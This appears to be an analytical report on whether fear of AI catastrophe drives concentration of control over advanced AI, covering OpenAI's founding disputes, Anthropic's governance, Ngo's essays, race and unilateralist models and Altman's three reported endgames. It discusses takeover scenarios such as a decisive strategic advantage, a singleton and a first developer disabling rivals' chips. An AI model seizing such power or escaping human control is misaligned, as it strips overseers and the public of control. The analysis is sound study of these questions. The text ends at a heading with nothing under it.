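# Whether safety-motivated actors drive concentration of control over advanced AI development

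## What control over advanced AI means and what the question asks

Concentration of control over advanced AI means that fewer people decide what AI to train, who may use it and what rules apply. The founders or chief executives of several companies that train the most capable systems say the technology could cause a catastrophe, and give preventing it as a main reason for building AI themselves. The question is whether this fear, together with distrust of rivals and a belief that they are fit to steer AI, has led such people to gather control. The alternative explanation is that money, computing power and ordinary ambition would have concentrated control whatever anyone feared.

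OpenAI's first two years show the difficulty. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a group of researchers launched it in December 2015 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Musk later testified that he had come to fear "a unipolar world where any one person would control AI", according to Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too*. He was thinking of Demis Hassabis, chief executive of DeepMind, a laboratory Google had bought in 2014. By September 2017 the founders were fighting over who would control OpenAI. Musk wanted to "unequivocally have initial control" of a planned for-profit company, though he said this would change quickly as its board grew. Co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". OpenAI (2024) published these emails to defend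 itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so the selection favours OpenAI, but ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the same quarrel.

The emails alone fit two explanations of the fight. The fear may have caused it, because founders who believed AGI would give its owner control of the world would not want a colleague to own it. Or it may have been a common start-up dispute over shares and titles, which these founders described in grander terms.

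### What the laboratories do and what their leaders fear

A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In training, many specialised chips process huge quantities of text, code and images, and adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run and alter the model, so most frontier laboratories keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the models.

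Some developers instead publish the weights (open weights). Others give a model, or its most dangerous functions, only to selected users (restricted release). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes one week in November 2026 in which Baidu published the weights of a new model and OpenAI gave only approved security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms and decides who gets which abilities. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2, which only organisations verified by Anthropic can use, has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology than Claude Fable 5.2.

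The main American laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (whose AI arm is Google DeepMind) and Meta. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models from these four between January and 18 November 2026: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Musk's company xAI was founded in 2023 and has since merged with his rocket firm SpaceX, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* noted. In China, the best-known developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu. The lead shifts between developers. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 passed a Google model at the top of a widely cited index of model ability.

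Their leaders fear three things. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that nobody intended and people cannot stop it. This fear has grown with the prospect of recursive self-improvement, when AI can train a more powerful successor by itself. That could lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027. The second fear is misuse, such as somebody asking a model for help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. The third is seizure of power, in which a small group uses AI to overrule everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, explains that AI would make this easier because a group with enough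 AI workers would not have to persuade the many people that large undertakings have always needed. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million.

These safety concerns can favor either concentrating or spreading control over AI. People who worry most about misuse have a reason to keep powerful models in few hands, while those who worry most about a dictator have a reason to spread them. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released correspondence, shows both concerns among OpenAI's founders. Altman wrote in a draft of the launch statement that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Less than a month later, Sutskever told his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous person with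 enough hardware could turn published work into something unsafe. Musk answered "Yup".

Each developer feels pressure to be less cautious for fear that another will finish first, and people in the field call this pressure race dynamics. In this report, a safety-motivated actor is a person or organisation whose stated main reason for acting on AI is to prevent catastrophe, whether or not the actor is sincere.

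### Three levels of control

Control over advanced AI can be concentrated in one person within a laboratory, in one laboratory within the industry, or in a few laboratories or a state relative to everyone else. People who argue about concentration often switch between these levels without noticing.

Control within a laboratory depends on who among the chief executive, founders, board, investors and staff can overrule the others. The 2017 dispute at OpenAI was about this kind of control. Musk had apparently told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that a company truly on track to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. 80,000 Hours gives another reason to doubt that people inside a laboratory can constrain it by leaving or refusing to cooperate: if AI systems replace more and more employees, fewer people will remain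 whose refusal would stop anything.

Across the industry, concentration of control depends on whether one laboratory can pull far ahead of the rest. The extreme case is a singleton, a single decision-maker with no effective rival. In its early plans, DeepMind used the word to mean one project that builds AGI without competitors. A laboratory could reach that position by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. The usual explanation of how this might happen is recursive self-improvement, in which the first company to automate AI research gets better AI, which does better research, and so on until nobody can catch up. 80,000 Hours takes this scenario seriously but allows that the feedback might die out or that competitors might follow within months.

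The widest level concerns how much say outsiders have over advanced AI. If five laboratories were evenly matched, no company would dominate, but the public might still have no say in what any of them built. A state could take decisions away from the companies and keep them to itself, or it could write rules that come to serve the firms they should restrain, which is called regulatory capture. 80,000 Hours points out that seizing a single institution, even a government, would not give anyone total control, because no institution today makes all the important decisions.

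Control can spread at one level while it concentrates at another. When Musk founded xAI, he spread control within the industry by giving OpenAI and Google another competitor. But he controlled the new company, which gave him the kind of authority his OpenAI co-founders had refused him. Little changed for people outside the industry. Whether his fear of an AI dictator "concentrated control" therefore depends on which level is being considered.

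Owning a company is also different from controlling it, as Anthropic's stock-market listing of 19 November 2026 shows. Anyone can now buy Anthropic shares, but the public shareholders together hold 49.9% of the votes on general matters. One special share, owned jointly by the seven co-founders, carries the other 50.1%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the board. It can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, only through the directors it picks, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. In its filing, Anthropic justified the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The listing spread ownership widely but left control with the founders and the trustees. That control is more concentrated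 than in an ordinary listed company, whose shareholders can vote out the whole board, but less concentrated than in a company that its founders run without any trust above them.

### Motive, justification and effect

The question also requires distinguishing between motive, effect and justification. Motive is why someone acted. Effect is how the action changed the distribution of control, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Justification is whether the action was right, given the dangers and the alternatives. An answer about one doesn't settle the others. A founder who sincerely fears a rival's AI may start a company that only adds to the competition, while one who cares only about money may end up with sole control. Someone who gains a great deal of control out of sincere fear may be right or wrong to do so.

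Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to act in ways that significantly raise their own power. He added that this did not make them selfish or even make their strategies misguided, since doing the right thing often involves gathering power. His claim is about the effect of how they tend to act, so people who admire them can accept it.

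Other critics make all three claims together. At least eighty researchers, executives and academics signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* just before Anthropic's listing, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The statement urges readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". "Attempt to amass power" is a claim about what Anthropic is doing and intends, "in the name of" hints that the stated motive is a cover, and "reckless" is a judgment about justification. The signatories include Nate Soares, who heads an institute that warns of extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster progress. These two seem unlikely to agree on why Anthropic's conduct is wrong, and may well agree only that the company is gathering power and should not.

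The claim that safety concern drives concentration is about effect, so testing it requires comparing how concentrated control is today with how concentrated it would be if these people had not been afraid. Nobody can rerun the last ten years to find out, but three kinds of evidence come closest.

People's private words are one kind of evidence of their motives. They carry more weight than speeches because they aren't written for the public, and the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI has put an unusual number of them on the public record. In June 2015 Altman privately proposed to Musk that five named people, including the two of them, should govern the new laboratory, and that "the 5 of us would decide" where the good of the world was unclear. But Musk was rich and known to fear AI, and Altman wanted his support, so Altman may have written what Musk wished to hear. A diary is better evidence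 because it isn't written to win someone's support. In a diary quoted by Mother Jones, Brockman wrote of wanting to "get out from Elon" and asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" they needed. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle who had been faithful to the founding purpose.

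Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed the statement against Anthropic, accuses its leaders of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting of it to prospective investors. The company's stock-market filing did describe a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude models helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. This gap is less damning than it looks, because a person can believe that self-improvement is both dangerous and profitable. The two statements show a conflict of interest, but not which belief guides the company.

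Conduct reveals more about motive, but only when pursuing safety and pursuing control would lead to different choices. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. In November some employees asked whether it should stop training better models even without a promise from competitors, and Amodei rejected the idea, according to reporting that Hashim and colleagues quote. Someone who only wants to win would keep training, but so would someone who believes the world is safer with a careful laboratory in front. Stronger evidence comes from cases where giving up control would clearly help safety, or at least not harm it, and the leader would lose something by doing so. A leader who keeps control in such a case has some reason other than safety.

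The remaining evidence comes from comparable actors without safety motives. By 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had dismissed Musk's fears about AI as "hysterical". Yet Zuckerberg runs one of the four main American laboratories and holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes through a special class of shares. If people who never shared the fear gather as much control as people who did, the fear is not needed to explain that control. The comparison is rough because there are only a handful of companies, and they react to one another. A safety-motivated laboratory might have gathered control out of fear and started a race that pushed a rival without that fear to do the same.

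Four answers compete to explain the record:

- Safety concern drives concentration, because people who expect catastrophe from AI in the wrong hands try to put it in their own.
- Safety concern drives concentration, and rightly, because a few careful developers are less dangerous than many careless ones.
- Other forces drive concentration, chiefly the cost of computing power, the pursuit of profit and personal ambition, and safety supplies the language.
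- Safety concern has mostly limited control, by leading people to found rival laboratories, bind themselves with trusts and boards, and ask governments for rules.

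## The view that fear of catastrophe leads people to seek control

People who hold this view don't need to think that safety-motivated actors are lying about their motives. They think that a sincere person with certain beliefs about AI would conclude that she ought to gain as much influence over it as she could. Her reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. AGI could kill everyone or decide permanently who rules, so even a small improvement in how it goes is worth more than almost anything else she could do.
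2. It may arrive within a few years.
3. Most of the people building it, and most of the officials who could restrain them, are careless about the danger.
4. She understands the danger and would be more careful.
5. So she should get influence over AI into her own hands, and it would be wrong to leave it to others.

The high stakes give her a reason to put this goal above money, comfort and the usual reluctance to push oneself forward. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", and he thinks it deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough to wield it. But the stakes alone don't lead her to seek control, since someone who agreed with all this might campaign for a worldwide ban. The shortage of time rules out slow methods, such as winning over the public or building new institutions. The carelessness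 of others rules out simply helping whichever laboratory is ahead. Because she is confident in herself, she concludes that the careful person in charge should be her.

People rarely state that confidence openly, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, came close in 2017. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) quotes him as writing that getting to the mindset a safe AI project would need "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares to actually work".

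The argument also requires that her pursuit of influence not add more danger than it removes, a condition missing from the list. Much of the theory about AI races concerns whether this condition holds.

### Ngo's account of a power-seeking community

Richard Ngo argued in July 2024 that a whole community had come to behave in this way. His essay, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, makes three claims, beginning with the one quoted earlier, that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". His examples of this were:

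- raising a lot of money
- gaining influence in governments and companies
- trying to control how people shape the values of AI systems
- favouring people who worry about AI for jobs and grants
- keeping research and model weights unpublished
- recruiting students, some of them still at school.

Ngo acknowledged that nobody gets anything done without seeking some control, but he thought the AI safety community did this more than most other advocacy groups.

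Ngo gave three reasons. People in AI safety tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and gaining power is an obvious way to get the results one wants. They also feel unusual urgency and responsibility, and many believe that the rest of the world will act too late and that somebody needs a central plan. Finally, the community focuses on elites with similar motives, partly because it is young and its subject is abstract. In the discussion afterwards, he added rapid growth as another reason. Fear of catastrophe directly explains the urgency and sense of responsibility, but not the elitism or the growth, which might lead any young movement with rich supporters to gather power. So even on Ngo's account, fear is only part of the cause.

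His second claim is that people strongly resist anyone who seems to be gaining power. He thought AI safety had already met some of this resistance. Critics had attacked laboratories for not publishing their models and billionaires for funding so much of the field. Journalists had written about it as a kind of conspiracy, and researchers in AI ethics had asked whose values the machines would follow. A movement for faster progress had also formed around open-source AI. Good intentions offer little protection, because people who seek power so often invent a worthy reason for it that outsiders sensibly look past the reason to who ends up with the power.

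The third claim is that such strategies will become riskier. People who took AGI seriously early can turn money and contacts into far more power later, if AI becomes as important as they expect. But as others realize how important AI is, people who are extremely good at power struggles will join in, and the early arrivals may lose to them.

Ngo proposed that people in AI safety work more on legitimacy, by informing the public and creating ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated, and that they care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI. He later added that they should give up the idea that it is their job to "ensure" that things go well, because anyone who has to guarantee an outcome will want to control everyone who might prevent it. He also described a loop in which attempts at control provoke resistance, which makes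 people more worried and leads them to seek more control. This is the essay's clearest explanation of how fear could concentrate control. If it is correct, people who meet resistance should then seek more control rather than back off.

### The replies to Ngo

After several readers pointed out that Ngo worked at OpenAI and hadn't said so in the original post, he added a note. One of them found it odd that he accused AI safety advocates of seeking power while working for a company that sought more of it than any group in history. The same reader objected that some of the behaviour he criticised was an attempt to stop that company. Ngo replied that everyone already expects big companies to seek power. That is a fair defence of his choice of subject, but the companies matter more than the advocacy groups in explaining why control over AI is concentrated, and the essay contains little about them.

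Other readers thought the community too varied for a single label. It includes university professors who have little to do with the organisations around San Francisco, and the head of one such organisation said that he tried to build neutral institutions and was at odds with other parts of the movement. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian who admits sharing friends, motives and many policies with the local Baptists but denies sharing a power base. He suggested judging such cases by how fiercely the factions fight and how many policies they share. He also said that people often reason their way into seeking power "semi-independently" after they start to care about AI risk. This is only his impression, but if true, it would be good evidence that the fear itself is responsible, since people would have reached the same conclusion without copying one another. He also conceded that the organisation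 whose head had objected was among the least power-seeking in the movement, which shows that people can fear catastrophe without seeking power.

Ngo's comparison with other movements is weaker still. One commenter asked how he knew that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, or the Fabian Society, which set out to bring socialism to Britain gradually, sought power any less. Ngo replied that he wasn't sure, and nobody in the exchange offered a measurement.

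Some readers accepted the description and defended the behaviour. Will Aldred suggested in reply to *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the community should also become better at winning power struggles. Another commenter went further, saying that achieving the community's goals would probably take "something much closer to 'our' people in power". He also wanted limits on how that power was used, and said that his own instincts were against such strategies. Ngo thought that a cognitive bias leads people who expect catastrophe to overrate the value of power. The commenter replied that his strategy depended more on why he expected catastrophe than on how likely he thought it was. The exchange shows that at least one person openly argues from the expectation of catastrophe to the need for power, but not how many others agree with him or with Ngo.

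The argument can also lead someone to want others to have control. One participant pointed out that asking the American government to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI gives almost no power to the person who asks. In another thread, Ngo said that most proposals for AI safety regulation would give safety advocates more power, because the advocates would help decide which models to allow. Either way, fewer people would make the decisions, so someone who never wanted power for herself could still help concentrate control.

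In the discussion of Ngo's 2025 talk, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a reader argued that the American left already worried about a few technology companies having too much power, and might join AI safety advocates in opposing them. Ngo agreed about the power of companies. But he wrote that the AI policy people he knew inside government tended to see the risk from AI as anarchy, and he thought such insiders would find it hard to oppose the growth of state power.

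A reviewer later rated Ngo's 2024 essay, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, at zero on the forum where it had appeared. The reviewer accepted the essay's facts but thought Ngo had badly underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue in the United States, even if its advocates behaved cooperatively.

### What a race does to careful teams

A careful person's pursuit of AGI may add to the danger, depending on how her rivals respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this.

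In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is large, ability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

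Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The calculation is easiest when no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

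- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous. That costs it *ε*/*n*.

The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

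The model also covers races in which each team knows only its own ability, and races in which each team knows everyone's. The table gives the formulas' values at *μ* = 1, where the full range of ability matters as much as the full range of caution.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no team knows any ability | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
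| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' abilities also raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leader who can see a rival close behind does so to stay ahead. However, extra teams can lower the risk when ability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own ability, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

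In the model, fear of what a rival might do can lead a careful team to cut corners, even if nobody is greedy. A founder who fears that a rival would use AGI to become a dictator counts even a technically successful AI in the rival's hands as a great loss, which *e* measures. A founder who feels no enmity but thinks her rival is careless also has a reason to cut corners, because she would rather take a small risk herself than let the rival take a larger one.

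The percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, that teams can't negotiate, and that a team can always trade safety for speed. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* doubted this last assumption, since an AI may need some kinds of safety to work at all. If so, even a ruthless team would take some precautions. The model also takes the number of teams as given, so it can't explain why a careful person would start another one.

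### When many people judge alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg offer one explanation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group in which any member can act alone to take a step that affects everyone in the group. They show that when all the members care only about the common good, and each relies on her own judgment of whether the step would help, someone will take it more often than is best. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

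The problem arises because one person can act even if everyone else decides not to. Suppose ten well-meaning people each consider founding an AI laboratory, and founding one would in fact make the world more dangerous. If each person judges independently and has a 90% chance of realising this, the chance that all ten realise it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That leaves about a 65% chance that at least one of them founds a laboratory.

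Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions. The winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. In the same way, the person who founds a "safer" laboratory is likely to be the one who most overestimates how much safer she would be. This would happen even if people judged themselves accurately on average, and the problem is worse if leaders also tend to overrate their own virtue.

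Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people would hold back from acting alone. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* lists three ways to apply it: the members of a group can agree on a procedure for deciding together, talk to one another before acting, or defer to what the others believe or do. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. The objection has some force, because when most of a group is wrong, the principle would stop the one member who is right.

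The unilateralist's curse casts doubt on founders who appoint themselves to save the world. But it also gives a reason to concentrate control by letting fewer people make dangerous decisions alone, for example by restricting who can publish the weights of a powerful model.

### A founder decides whether to enter

An invented example shows how a careful person might decide to join a race. A founder has one rival, who is already trying to build AGI. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if he builds it and 10% if she does. If she enters, she has a 40% chance of beating him, but competition makes them both hurry, which adds 3 percentage points of risk whoever wins.

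If she stays out, the risk is 20%. If she enters, it is:

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% + 3% = 19%

So she enters the race. Entering lowers the risk if her chance of winning multiplied by her safety advantage is larger than the risk that the race adds. Here the product is 4 points and the added risk is 3. With these odds, she has to be at least 7.5 points safer than her rival to break even. If she is no safer than he is, her entry raises the risk by 3 points to 23%, although she believes it lowers the risk by one point.

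Now suppose that the rival thinks about her exactly as she thinks about him. He puts the risk at 10% in his own hands and 20% in hers. If he drops out, he expects her to win, with a 20% risk. If he competes, he has the remaining 60% chance of winning, and by his estimate the risk is:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% + 3% = 17%

So he competes too. He would do so even if his chance of winning were only 40%, since his estimate of the overall risk would then be 19%, the same as hers. They can't both be right about who is safer. If they are equally dangerous, the race makes the risk 3 percentage points higher than if either built AGI alone, whether the true risk from each is 10% or 20%.

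The founder would also want to keep going once she had entered. If more money, chips and researchers raised her chance of winning from 40% to 80%, her estimate of the risk would fall from 19% to 15%. She would think that every increase in her power made the world safer. She might sincerely believe this and still behave just like someone who only wanted to win.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026), who worked at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, describes something similar at the real laboratories. In his account, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic who worried about AI did much of the work that made it more powerful, and justified this in the name of safety. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that useful safety research needed stronger models. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, supported him. When Irving moved to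 DeepMind, he told his new colleagues that they had to catch up, and in 2020 he helped start its first large language model.

Ngo expects that the people who launched ChatGPT told themselves that someone else would do it if they didn't. But he points out that the most likely "someone else" was another group of safety-minded researchers with the same excuse. He also says that Amodei's racing for OpenAI helped create the problem that Amodei now claims to be solving by racing for Anthropic.

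Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals, and he now thinks the community has lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds. He wants people to choose as if they were deciding for many others in the same position, which he says would make them much less likely to justify racing "because we're the good guys". In the example, a founder who followed this rule would ask what happens if both sides enter, and her 1-point gain would disappear if she and her rival were equally safe.

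His testimony has limits. He is describing former colleagues he has fallen out with politically and intellectually, he admits he doesn't remember well how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, and he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He also says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. That fits an explanation based on ordinary ambition at least as well as one based on fear. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* draws the opposite lesson from the same history, concluding that preventing disaster would take far more political power than the community has.

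### Entering a race and refusing to share control

The argument from fear explains quite well why a worried person would start a laboratory and try to outcompete the others. At first, however, a new laboratory spreads control across the industry. Control becomes more concentrated only if she pulls far ahead or keeps others out of decisions about what she builds. The argument does much less to explain why she would exclude them.

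The founder in the example could offer her rival a joint project. If its risk were halfway between her 10% and his 20%, and they no longer had to race, the total risk would be 15%. She would prefer that to the 19% she expects from competing, and he would prefer it to his 17%. She should accept any joint project she thinks has a risk below 19%. To refuse, she would have to believe that sharing control would eliminate more than nine-tenths of her safety advantage.

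Theorists who worry about races tend to recommend this kind of cooperation. Armstrong and colleagues advise teams to merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, since fewer teams and less enmity usually mean less risk. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* imagines that OpenAI and Anthropic each give themselves a 5% chance of building safe superintelligence and give the other a 2.5% chance. If they understand the problem in the same way, they should share what they know and find out whose approach is better. OpenAI's charter promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

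The founder may have honest reasons to refuse a merger. She may not trust her rival to keep his side of the bargain, or may expect him to push her out once he has her researchers. If she fears that he will make himself a dictator, she may not want to help him at all. A merger would also replace two laboratories with one, so people who merged on the basis of the race model would concentrate control across the industry even as they shared it between themselves.

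These reasons are weaker inside a laboratory, where the people who want a say are often colleagues who joined because they had the same fear. A founder can't easily call them careless. The high stakes can even be a reason to deny her control, as when Sutskever and Brockman refused Musk control of OpenAI, citing the danger of a dictatorship. Fear of catastrophe alone therefore doesn't explain why a founder would refuse to share control with equally worried colleagues. She must also think her judgment is better than theirs, or want control for some other reason.

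## The view that control in careful hands is safer

Even if fear of catastrophe leads people to concentrate control over AI, they may be right to do so. Serious defenders of this view argue that a few careful developers, or even one, would be less likely to cause a disaster than many competing ones.

### What fewer developers would make easier

The race model implies that a developer with no competitors has no reason to skip tests to finish first. 80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power one of the world's most pressing problems, but it accepts this point and lists two other benefits of concentration. If only one actor had access to the most dangerous capabilities, far fewer people could use AI to make a biological weapon. And if one country held all the power, the great powers could no longer go to war with each other.

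Concentration also has practical advantages. Inspectors can watch three companies more closely than thirty. Spies have fewer copies of the weights to target, though a single project would also be more valuable to steal from. A developer that is far ahead can use part of its lead to be cautious. With a twelve-month lead, it can stop for six months to study a worrying result and still be first, which a company two weeks ahead can't do.

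The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that the speed of progress would determine whether one project gained a decisive strategic advantage. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, a rival a few months behind would have no time to catch up. If the change took decades, several projects would probably advance together. A project with a decisive advantage could use it to form a singleton, a term Bostrom used broadly enough to cover a democratic world government or a set of enforceable global rules as well as a dictatorship. The appeal of a singleton is that it could end arms races and other problems that rivals can't solve among themselves. Bostrom thought a singleton could be good or bad, and he recommended that developers collaborate and build superintelligence for everyone's benefit.

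Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would and should take charge of developing superintelligence. He thought that start-ups couldn't protect their secrets from Chinese spies and that private chief executives shouldn't command superintelligence. He also argued that a healthy lead over China would leave time for safety work. Hassabis, whose company had once hoped to be the only project building AGI, has suggested an international centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. Both proposals would reduce racing among American companies, but Aschenbrenner's could make the race with China worse.

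### Anthropic's reason for building what it fears

Anthropic argues in its constitution for Claude that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The company calls this a calculated bet. The argument doesn't require a single developer. Anthropic's 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* gives a reason for Amodei's older view that safety research needs stronger models: some dangers may appear only in very capable ones.

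The argument depends on five premises, and evidence could show any of them to be false:

1. Powerful AI is coming anyway. This is false if Anthropic's withdrawal would noticeably slow the industry, or if the leading developers would all stop under an agreement that someone could enforce.
2. Anthropic is more careful than the developers it competes with. This is false if independent testers find its models and security no safer than theirs.
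3. A careful company does more good at the frontier than behind it. This is false if researchers can find the same flaws in older or open-weight models, or if rivals copy Anthropic's products and ignore its precautions.
4. The good it does outweighs the pressure it adds to the race. This is false if rivals respond to its models mainly by hurrying.
5. It will choose caution when caution is expensive. This is false if it carries on after meeting a danger that it had said would make it stop.

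The first premise is much easier to believe about one company than about all of them because, as Ngo said of the ChatGPT team, the most likely "someone else" may have the same excuse. The fourth premise is the hardest to check because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

On the fifth point, Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 is mixed evidence. It dropped its promise to pause that month, but it also refused to give the American military unlimited use of Claude and lost its government contracts as a result.

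### The three futures Altman described

In the week of 13 October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the race for the most advanced AI might end, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026). The account comes from The Information, a technology news site, which relied on people familiar with the conversation. Other outlets have repeated this account but don't independently confirm it.

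In the first future, an international inspection agency would audit the most powerful systems before release and oversee how much computing power anyone used, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors the use of nuclear energy. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed something similar in 2023, according to HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局 最壞可癱瘓公司硬件算力*.

The second, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Hassabis, would merge the leading laboratories into one organisation modelled on CERN. That organisation could then supply models to participating countries, according to Correio do Estado.

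In the third scenario, the first company to build AI that improves itself becomes rich and powerful enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run their models. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after Yudkowsky, and told staff "Obviously I think that one's terrible". He said he included it only for completeness. "Melting" GPUs need not mean physically destroying them, since a dominant company could also cut off its rivals' supply of chips.

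The futures differ in who would hold control and in who could take it away:

| Future | Who would decide what AI to build | Who could remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | The laboratories, within the agency's limits | Boards and shareholders could replace a laboratory's leaders; member governments could replace the agency's |
| Joint laboratory | Its director and the member governments | The member governments, if enough of them agreed |
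| One dominant company | Its chief executive, founders or board | Whoever held the votes inside the company, or a government that was still strong enough to act |

An agency would leave several developers in place, but it could inspect only where governments let it. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009. HK01 doubts that countries would accept common rules for a technology they treat as a strategic asset.

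A joint laboratory would end the race among its members, but not the race with countries that stayed out. Putting the best models, researchers and chips in one place would also give the laboratory enormous influence. Voters in member countries could influence its director only through their governments, and citizens of other countries couldn't influence the director at all.

The third future is closest to what a safety-motivated actor might sincerely want. According to HK01, Yudkowsky has argued that whoever first masters superintelligence would need to act decisively to stop others from building dangerous versions. This plan aims to prevent extinction, whereas Altman described a company crushing its competitors, but the effect on a rival whose chips stopped working would be much the same. If every additional developer really is a mortal danger, the first to succeed has a reason to disable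 the rest.

Altman appeared to favour the agency. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* also quotes him as saying on a podcast that it is "much better for the world for there to be multiple AI efforts". These views are consistent, but they also suit his company, because OpenAI would stay in business under an agency but not after a merger. He reportedly told the same staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. The company plans to choose within a year which future to promote.

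A more limited form of shared oversight may come sooner. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a private body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to regulate themselves. Infobae reports that Meta and the chip maker Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors.

### If the careful holder turns out to be wrong

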